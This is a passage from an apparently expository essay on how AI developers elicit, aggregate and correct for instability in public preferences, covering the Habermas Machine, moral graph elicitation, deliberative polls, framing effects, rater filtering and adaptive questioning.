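This is somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants to use the median rule, but the rule is sure to be strategyproof only if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a line the developer knows in advance. In New Haven, a fifth of people still didn't fit the line. The researchers also found their lines afterwards, by looking for the order of options that fit the most people, whereas a developer who gives people a dial from 0 to 10 chooses the line beforehand. On eight of the issues, the best order changed after discussion.

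Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated people who revise their rankings as they hear one another's. When these people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create majority cycles instead of removing them.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an AI mediator in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is known for his work on reasoned public debate. It helps a small group, typically of five, to write a statement that they can all support, without their ever talking to one another:

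1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, for example about immigration or the minimum wage.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The people rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
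5. The language model revises the statement in the light of the criticisms, the system selects again, and the people make a final choice.

The reward model in the third step makes a separate prediction for each person, unlike those in ordinary RLHF. The designers also chose the voting rule explicitly instead of getting Borda by default. They used the Schulze method, which always selects an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one.

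In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The successful statements included the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. People's own positions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when they just read and responded to one another's opinions. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

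It is less clear what the convergence means. People may have discovered common ground they already had. But they had also all just read the same statement, which a system had selected because it predicted they would like it, and a statement can be likable because it is pleasant and vague. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the AI's own bias caused the movement. However, they asked for people's positions at the end of the exercise, when lasting preferences can't be distinguished from ones constructed for the occasion.

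A chatbot can also help before people meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. In some groups, members first thought the issue through with a chatbot instructed not to steer them. The quality of their discussion was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that hadn't reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than in groups whose members had reflected without help. The benefit was greatest where people disagreed. The scores measure how well people argued, including whether they gave reasons and respected counterarguments, but not whether they ended up with better opinions.

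### Asking which values are wiser

The Habermas Machine works with people's positions on an issue, while Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to elicit the values behind those positions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend wants it to be open and to feel intimate, but only intimacy counts as a value.

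In **moral graph elicitation**, a chatbot interviews people about what an AI system should attend to when it answers a particular message. One of the messages came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. The chatbot turns each person's answers into a *values card*, which spells out criteria precise enough to judge a reply by. One card might be about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another about helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgment adds a link from one card to another, and the links form the moral graph, in which the values that people consider wisest rank highest.

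This procedure uses participants' judgments about how someone ought to change their mind as its data, whereas most procedures treat a change of mind as something that happens before data collection. It resembles asking for meta-preferences, except that participants judge what is wiser in the situation and not only what they would want for themselves.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked first. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose in the graph, though nobody had named these women as experts.

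I would give less weight to the satisfaction figures than to participants' reports that they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. That is a good result for the interview, but it also suggests that the interview helped form some of the values it recorded, and a chatbot with different follow-up questions might have helped form others. The judgments about wisdom are still votes on pairs, so they can form cycles. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

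### Public input in written rules

Developers can put the results of a consultation into a document that guides training, as OpenAI did when it amended its Model Spec after its 2025 survey. Anthropic had tried a more direct version in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts how the company worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, and about 1,000 Americans to draft a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and Anthropic trained a model on the principles with the broadest support. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

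"Broadest support" here means support across clusters of opinion, rather than the most votes overall. Suppose 70% of voters belong to one cluster and 30% to another. One statement has the support of 90% of the large cluster but only 10% of the small one, while a second has 65% support in both. The first wins on total votes, 66% to 65%. A *bridging* rule might multiply the two clusters' rates of agreement, which gives 0.09 for the first statement and 0.42 for the second.

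Statements that nearly everyone supports can be too vague to use. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example "The AI should always do the right thing", from the Anthropic exercise. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, address this by adding more stages. GPT-4 turns points of consensus into policy clauses, experts and members of the public revise them, and the public votes on the result. One trial of this process produced guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice.

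### When a change of mind is acceptable

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives three reasons for accepting the influence of a deliberative poll. People can agree that the procedure is fair without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants learn about the subject. Those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as good.

Hewitt and colleagues then compared the effects of chatbot conversations with those of four past polls. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from the polls, while a control group discussed travel. Opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but only among people who had discussed them. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls, didn't shrink after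 the chatbot conversations. Perhaps people need to hear from an opponent in person for the gap to narrow.

As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a similar shift doesn't prove that a similar process produced it. The comparison is also only as reliable as the polls themselves. Suppose Nina joins a poll about the caution dial, and her group's moderator privately wants the highest setting. The moderator is skilled and says nothing false, but lets people with frightening stories about missed illnesses speak first and asks them sympathetic follow-up questions, while giving the others a polite thank-you. Nina prefers a setting of 5 when she arrives and 7 when she leaves.

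Requiring accurate information wouldn't stop this, since everything Nina heard was true. Testing her beliefs afterwards would work better. If she now thinks that chatbots miss illnesses far more often than they do, true stories have misled her. But she might have the facts right and care more about the danger she heard most about.

The briefing was balanced, and the discussion may have been too, judged only by speaking time. Comparing groups would reveal the bias, because this moderator's groups would move further towards caution than the others. Balance is also hard to define, because giving a strong case and a weak one equal time can make them look equally good.

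For a stricter test, the organisers could show Nina a recording, tell her what the moderator wanted, and see whether she stays at 7 once she knows how she was influenced. If she goes back to 5, she evidently doesn't accept the way she was persuaded, though she might also be rejecting a good argument because she distrusts the person who drew it out. If she stays at 7, that is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed.

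Nina's endorsement on the day counts for as little as it did after the loaded question. It would mean more if she still approved after seeing the recording and hearing the best case for a lower setting. Pettigrew's requirement of approval beforehand also helps here, because she agreed to a balanced discussion and didn't get one.

Persistence is the least useful of the five for judging fairness. If Nina still wants 7 a year later, that may only mean the moderator was persuasive. False feedback about people's political opinions still had an effect after a week, and people forget good arguments. But a developer can use persistence to judge whether a setting based on the poll will still suit the participants when they use it.

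### Objections and replies

**The organiser chooses which proposals participants discuss.** Meta asked participants in its 2024 forum how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which left little room for anyone who didn't want agents to provide them. Meta concluded in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the public in the participating countries broadly supports a vision of personalised AI.

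Organisers reply that outsiders check their materials. Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum, and participants choose what to ask the experts. These safeguards do more to prevent slanted answers than narrow questions. Letting participants write the proposals, as on Polis, widens the agenda but also produces more statements like the one about doing the right thing. The sponsor also decides what to do with the results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says Meta will publish more about how it acts on them, which would at least let outsiders see which results it ignored.

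One worry about deliberation is that people conform. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes three versions of this worry: that members of a group become more alike, that the group moves towards whichever extreme it was already nearer, and that it moves towards the views of its dominant members. The paper found little sign that any of these happens routinely or strongly in deliberative polls. Agreement also fell on most of the issues that List and colleagues studied, which suggests the same thing. But these polls have trained moderators and balanced briefings, so the results don't necessarily apply to a group chat set up by a developer.

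**A small group represents everyone else.** The 1,545 people who deliberated in 2023 were 9.4% of those the pollsters first interviewed. Weighting can correct for age and education, but not so easily for interest in AI. Using AI to run the discussion may add to the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people who see little benefit in AI are less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, while people who see a lot of benefit are more willing.

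One way to include more people is to send AI agents in their place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) found that such agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented. But agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, which gives people the same reason to exaggerate as averaging does on the caution dial. Most of the 746 participants in a related study would rather have taken part themselves, though they preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI model.

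Simulating the public entirely looks much less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using 498 agents built from real participants' first survey answers. The agents matched neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Even in a perfectly representative sample, the participants have deliberated and the system's users have not. If participants move from 5 to 7 while everyone else stays at 5, a developer who chooses 7 gives most users a setting they don't want. Fishkin argues that they would want it if they had thought about it under good conditions. Preference purifiers make a similar claim about what people would choose without their mistakes, but a deliberative poll provides some evidence for Fishkin's claim, since real people deliberated and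 changed their minds. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests publicising the participants' reasons so that others can consider them too. Users who find the reasons convincing may come to prefer 7, but if most users don't, the developer has grounds to doubt that the sample represented them.

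## Ways to measure and limit the effect of asking

A developer who wants the preferences people had before a survey needs to know how much the survey changed those preferences. Four checks help measure the change. The costs given for the first and last come from guidelines by Ghafouri and colleagues.

| Check | What it isolates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items within the survey | How much a person's answers vary when the question stays the same | 5–8% more answers |
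| Randomise the wording or order | The difference between two versions' average effects | No extra answers, but only half as many for each version |
| Leave one group unasked until the end | The effect of earlier questions, apart from the passage of time | One answer from each person in the extra group |
| Ask again after a week or two | Whether an effect lasts | 20–30% of the items again |

Repeating some questions costs little. If five raters each give 2,000 ratings at 50 cents, the ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, so that people can't just remember their first answer. Repeats show that answers vary, but not why. In their second study of kidney choices, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm every choice. People went back to change their answers to repeated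 cases less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain few of the inconsistencies.

Random
ised wording needs a large sample. If answers on the caution dial have a standard deviation of 3 points, the developers need about 140 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, and about 565 to detect half a point. The versions must also mean the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" can fairly be compared with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is this response accurate?" can't fairly be compared with "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the second question adds a requirement.

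An average can hide how wording affects individuals. In the PluriHarms data, two differently worded requests about reverse-engineering an app had almost the same average harm rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These raters may have been careless, or the wording may have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Comparing two groups who each see one version would miss this. Showing both versions to the same people would reveal it, but the first version may influence their answer to the second, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing them several days apart.

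The kidney studies lacked a control group that was asked only at the end. Suppose a random half of the health assistant's panel answers in March, June and September, and the other half answers only in September. News about chatbots reaches both halves, so a difference between their September answers must come from the earlier questions. Comparing the settings people choose in the app, instead of their answers, would also avoid any effect of the September question itself.

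People drop out of long studies, which can distort both this comparison and a delayed follow-up. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, only 29 of the 82 people recruited answered all 600 questions. If people with little interest in the subject leave the half that answers three times, the developers will be comparing interested people with everyone. They should recruit both halves in March and still invite people who skipped the June questions to answer in September.

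### Comparisons that no wording reverses

Suppose these checks confirm that Nina wants a caution setting of 5 after a neutral question and 7 after one that mentions missed illnesses. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to draw conclusions from such answers without deciding which one is right. They count option $x$ as better than option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

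$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } X \text{ containing both options and every } d$$

Here $C(X,d)$ is the person's choice from the menu $X$ under the frame $d$. A frame is a feature of the question, such as its wording, that should not affect the answer.

If Nina always prefers settings closer to her current ideal, she chooses 5 over any lower setting and 7 over any higher one after either question, so the method keeps those comparisons. But she chooses 5 over 7 after the neutral question and 7 over 5 after the other, so neither counts as better. The same is true of any two settings from 5 to 7. The method therefore rules out settings outside that range but doesn't rank the ones within it.

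This partial ranking can't contain a cycle. If $x$ beat $y$, $y$ beat $z$ and $z$ beat $x$, a person choosing from all three would have to pick an option that they never choose when the one that beats it is available, which is a contradiction. So nobody could use the ranking to run a money pump like the one that took 149 points from the student. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice.

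However, adding a frame can only remove comparisons. If a question is alarming enough to make Nina choose 10 over 7, the method no longer ranks 7 above 10. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst exclude choices made under confusion or manipulation if the analyst states the reasons. People can then disagree about which questions were fair, which brings back part of the dispute about true preferences.

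### Estimating preferences from people who resist the frame

Bernheim and Rangel's method also requires knowing what each person would choose under every frame, but most surveys ask each person only once. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what a developer can still learn about the group from such surveys.

Suppose the developers ask people to choose between two styles of answer, A and B, on a form that preselects one at random. When A is preselected, 70% choose A. When B is preselected, 40% do. If preselecting a style only ever pulls people towards it, then anyone who chooses A when B is preselected would have chosen A either way, so 40% of people would always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when A is preselected would always choose B.

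| What people would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Choose A whichever style is selected | 40% |
| Choose B whichever style is selected | 30% |
| Choose whichever style is selected | 30% |

Among the 70% who choose consistently, A's share is 40/70, or 57%. Its share in the whole population depends on the other 30%, who follow the form, and ranges from 40% if they all really prefer B to 70% if they all prefer A.

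Averaging the two versions gives 55%, but it biases the result towards 50% because it counts everyone who follows the form as half a vote for each style. Goldin and Reck point out that this bias could change the outcome of a vote that requires more than a simple majority.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The style a person prefers doesn't depend on which one the form selects.
2. The people who see each version are alike, which random assignment ensures on average.
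3. People who would choose the same style either way prefer that style.
4. The form never pushes anyone away from the selected style.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both versions. For example, raters might always choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough.

If the fourth assumption fails, the results become much less precise. Suppose 10% of people resent the preselection and always choose the other style. They account for 10 points of both the 40% who chose A against the form and the 30% who chose B against it. That leaves 30% who always choose A and 20% who always choose B, so A's share among consistent people is 60%. Up to 30% of people could behave this way, so without the assumption, A's share is between 57% and 100% among consistent people and between 10% and 100% in the population.

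**People who follow the frame may want something different from people who choose consistently.** If they have no preference that ought to count, the 57% figure is final. If they do have one, the developers need to know whether it resembles the preferences of everyone else. Goldin and Reck studied a large US firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998, which raised participation from 49% to 86%. Under the four assumptions, 63% of employees chose consistently, and 78% of those wanted to join. But groups in which fewer employees chose consistently were also less keen on the plan. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees wanted to join. A model in which people accept the default when they have little at stake gave an estimate of 69%.

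Another method is to make some people less susceptible to the frame. Suppose a random half of the health assistant's panel gets more time, and the share choosing A in that half is 64% under one form and 44% under the other, instead of 70% and 40%. The share who always choose A has risen from 40% to 44%, and the share who always choose B from 30% to 36%. So 10% of people stopped following the form, and 40% of those preferred A. This works only if the extra time helps people act on a preference they already had. If they use the time to develop a preference, the estimate describes one that the developers helped to create.

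**Lasting change.** The first assumption fails if the form changes what people go on to prefer. Suppose the 30% who follow it come to prefer whichever style it selected. Then 70% of people prefer A after one version and 40% after the other, and both figures are correct. The range now describes the results developers can bring about by choosing a version, rather than their uncertainty about a fixed population. They can test for lasting change by asking people again later with a neutral form.

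The assumptions also allow one kind of lasting change. If both versions mention missed illnesses and move people towards B equally, a person's preference still doesn't depend on which version they saw. The calculation then works, but it estimates what people prefer after the survey.

### Dropping or down-weighting raters

Developers who train a reward model usually want one label for each comparison. When answers are unstable, they often give less weight to the people who seem unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference and estimates it together with every annotator's reliability. The method alternates between inferring the preferences from the labels and measuring how well each annotator matches them, using each result to update the other.

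This hidden preference is not meant in the paper as a single objectively correct answer. But such a method can't easily distinguish a careless rater from one who firmly holds a minority view, since both often disagree with the inferred answer. It may even learn to reverse a consistent dissenter's votes, counting a vote for B as evidence for A.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticizes the standard measures of agreement between annotators because removing people who disagree improves the scores. A developer can therefore exclude a minority and make the data appear better. This does the most harm on subjective questions, such as whether a message is toxic.

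Judging raters by whether they agree with themselves seems fairer, but that depends heavily on how developers measure self-agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed many verdicts on harmfulness. They compared the variation in each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in random sets of that rater's scores, rather than repeating questions. A rater who gives 10 to a question about recognising self-harm and 95 to a request for methods looks inconsistent by this measure, but may be drawing a sensible distinction. The raters removed by the filter were also more permissive on average.

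Filtering out raters can change the result if it removes more people from one side than the other. Suppose 60 raters prefer direct answers and 40 prefer guarded ones, and a filter drops 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. Support for direct answers rises from 60% to 69%. Developers can check for this by comparing the views of the people they keep with those of the people they drop. If the views differ, the developers are deciding whose opinions count as well as removing noise. Dropping individual unstable answers causes a similar problem. People waver most on close calls, so the remaining data will make hard questions look easier than they are.

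Developers could instead keep everyone's labels and record who gave them, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. A reward model can then represent several points of view rather than one average. However, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators were more accurate for people with popular opinions than for people with unusual ones. Having more labels from a person made no significant difference to accuracy, so asking people with unusual opinions more questions may not solve the problem.

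### Abstaining and richer questions

Giving people a way to decline should keep some non-attitudes out of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend options such as "unsure" and "cannot judge", with no penalty for using them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* adds that a tie can be a real answer from someone who has compared two responses and likes them equally.

Developers need to distinguish people who find two answers equally good from people who have no basis for judging. Suppose 40 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 have no view. If everyone must choose, and those without a view pick at random, A gets 60% of the votes and a Bradley–Terry score 0.41 above B's. If the 40 can abstain, A gets 67% of the votes and a score 0.69 above B's. If the developers record those abstentions as ties worth half a vote each, A gets 60% again. Recording ties would be right if the 40 people found the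 answers equally good, but not if they had no basis for judging.

Letting people abstain can also change whose views are represented. People who lack confidence may abstain even when they have a view, and others may click "unsure" because it is quicker. Developers who offer the option should check whether some groups use it much more than others.

More detailed questions can reveal what a single comparison leaves out. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking separately whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written, because a person judging overall quality may think of accuracy one time and clarity the next. According to work reviewed in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, combining ratings, comparisons and written descriptions can also produce better reward models than using only one of them.

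But more detailed questions can also shape the answers. Asking separately about caution can suggest to people that it matters, so they may give it more weight in their overall judgment. For developers who still want an overall rating, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest guidance such as "prioritize accuracy over fluency". This should make the ratings more consistent, but partly by replacing the raters' priorities with the developers', which defeats the purpose if the raters are meant to represent the public.

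### Adaptive questioning

Asking fewer questions would give the process fewer chances to change what people prefer. One way to ask fewer is adaptive questioning, also called active learning, in which an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next comparison. If someone has repeatedly given the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, another easy case would reveal little, so the algorithm chooses a case whose answer it can't predict.

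*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated people who weighed between 3 and 15 features of each case. When the weights stayed the same, two adaptive methods learned them faster than random questions did. The researchers then changed the weights partway through a series of up to 50 questions.

With five features, the better adaptive method recovered even from a switch to completely new weights, overtaking random questioning within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine an estimate of the old preference.

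The better adaptive method kept its advantage when random error affected only the answers, but lost it when the weights varied from one question to the next. A developer who asks each question only once can't tell which kind of instability is present, so it makes sense to repeat the questions before relying on an adaptive method.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones. This helps if people need practice before they settle on a view. But if the questions changed the person's preference, the recent answers reflect that change most strongly, so favouring them puts the later preference ahead of the earlier one. The simulations don't cover this case, because the preference weights changed at a preset time regardless of the questions.

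Adaptive questioning also makes the effect of asking harder to measure. Suppose Nina's first answer happens to be cautious, and the algorithm then shows her a series of cases about missed illnesses. Someone whose first answer was less cautious sees different cases. If the two end up further apart, the developers can't tell whether they always differed or the questions drove them apart. The developers could check by choosing some of the questions at random and giving everyone the same few at the end.

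### Deciding with a range

The developers may still know only that between 40% and 70% of people prefer style A, so they can't say which style has a majority. Surveying more people won't narrow this range, because it comes from the 30% whose answers depend on the form of the question.

Standard RLHF would hide the difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% share puts A's score 0.85 above B's, while a 40% share puts it 0.41 below. If the language model starts out equally likely to use either style and the developers optimise with $\beta = 5$, it will use A about 69 times as often as B in the first case, and B about 8 times as often as A in the second. A preselected box on a form would therefore determine which style the model uses for nearly everyone.

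The developers could instead use the range in training. If the range includes 50%, they can leave the comparison out or treat it as a tie. If it runs from 70% to 85%, A is preferred throughout, and they can train on the score gap for 70% (0.85) rather than the one for 85% (1.73). Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest training more cautiously where ratings are unstable.

**A setting that is acceptable across the range.** On the caution dial, Nina wants either 5 or 7, and the other four people want 2, 3, 8 and 9. The table shows the total distance between each setting and the five people's preferred settings.

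| Setting | Total distance if Nina wants 5 | Total distance if Nina wants 7 | Most it can exceed the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The best total is 12 in both cases. A setting of 6 is never the best, but it is never more than 1 point worse, so the minimax-regret rule selects it. The developers could instead set a standard, such as having at least four of the five people within 3 points of what they want. Settings of 5 and 6 meet this standard whichever answer the developers use for Nina, and 7 fails it with either answer. They can then choose between 5 and 6 without deciding what Nina really wants.

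Both methods depend on which questions the developers consider. If they add a wording that moves Nina to 9, the setting with the smallest maximum regret rises from 6 to 6.5. Somebody who wanted a more cautious assistant could therefore influence the result by adding an alarming question. The developers should decide which wordings are fair before they see the answers.

They could also let users choose between A and B. Under all four assumptions, at least 40% of people want A and at least 30% want B, so offering both is reasonable anywhere in the range. But the app still needs a default style, and the people who followed the form may well keep it.

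**Deferring the decision.** Waiting makes sense if the developers can learn something that would narrow the range. They could give people the relevant facts, let them try both styles for two weeks, and then ask a neutral question. This could change some preferences too, but people would at least be responding to the styles themselves rather than to a preselected box.

Meanwhile, the assistant keeps its current setting, which may be the one most people would reject. Keeping it does little harm if the choice is about tone, but can do great harm if the assistant is failing to send seriously ill people to a doctor. Waiting also won't help if the people who follow the form have no preference between the styles. The developers then have to choose the default themselves, and they shouldn't present it as what the public asked for.
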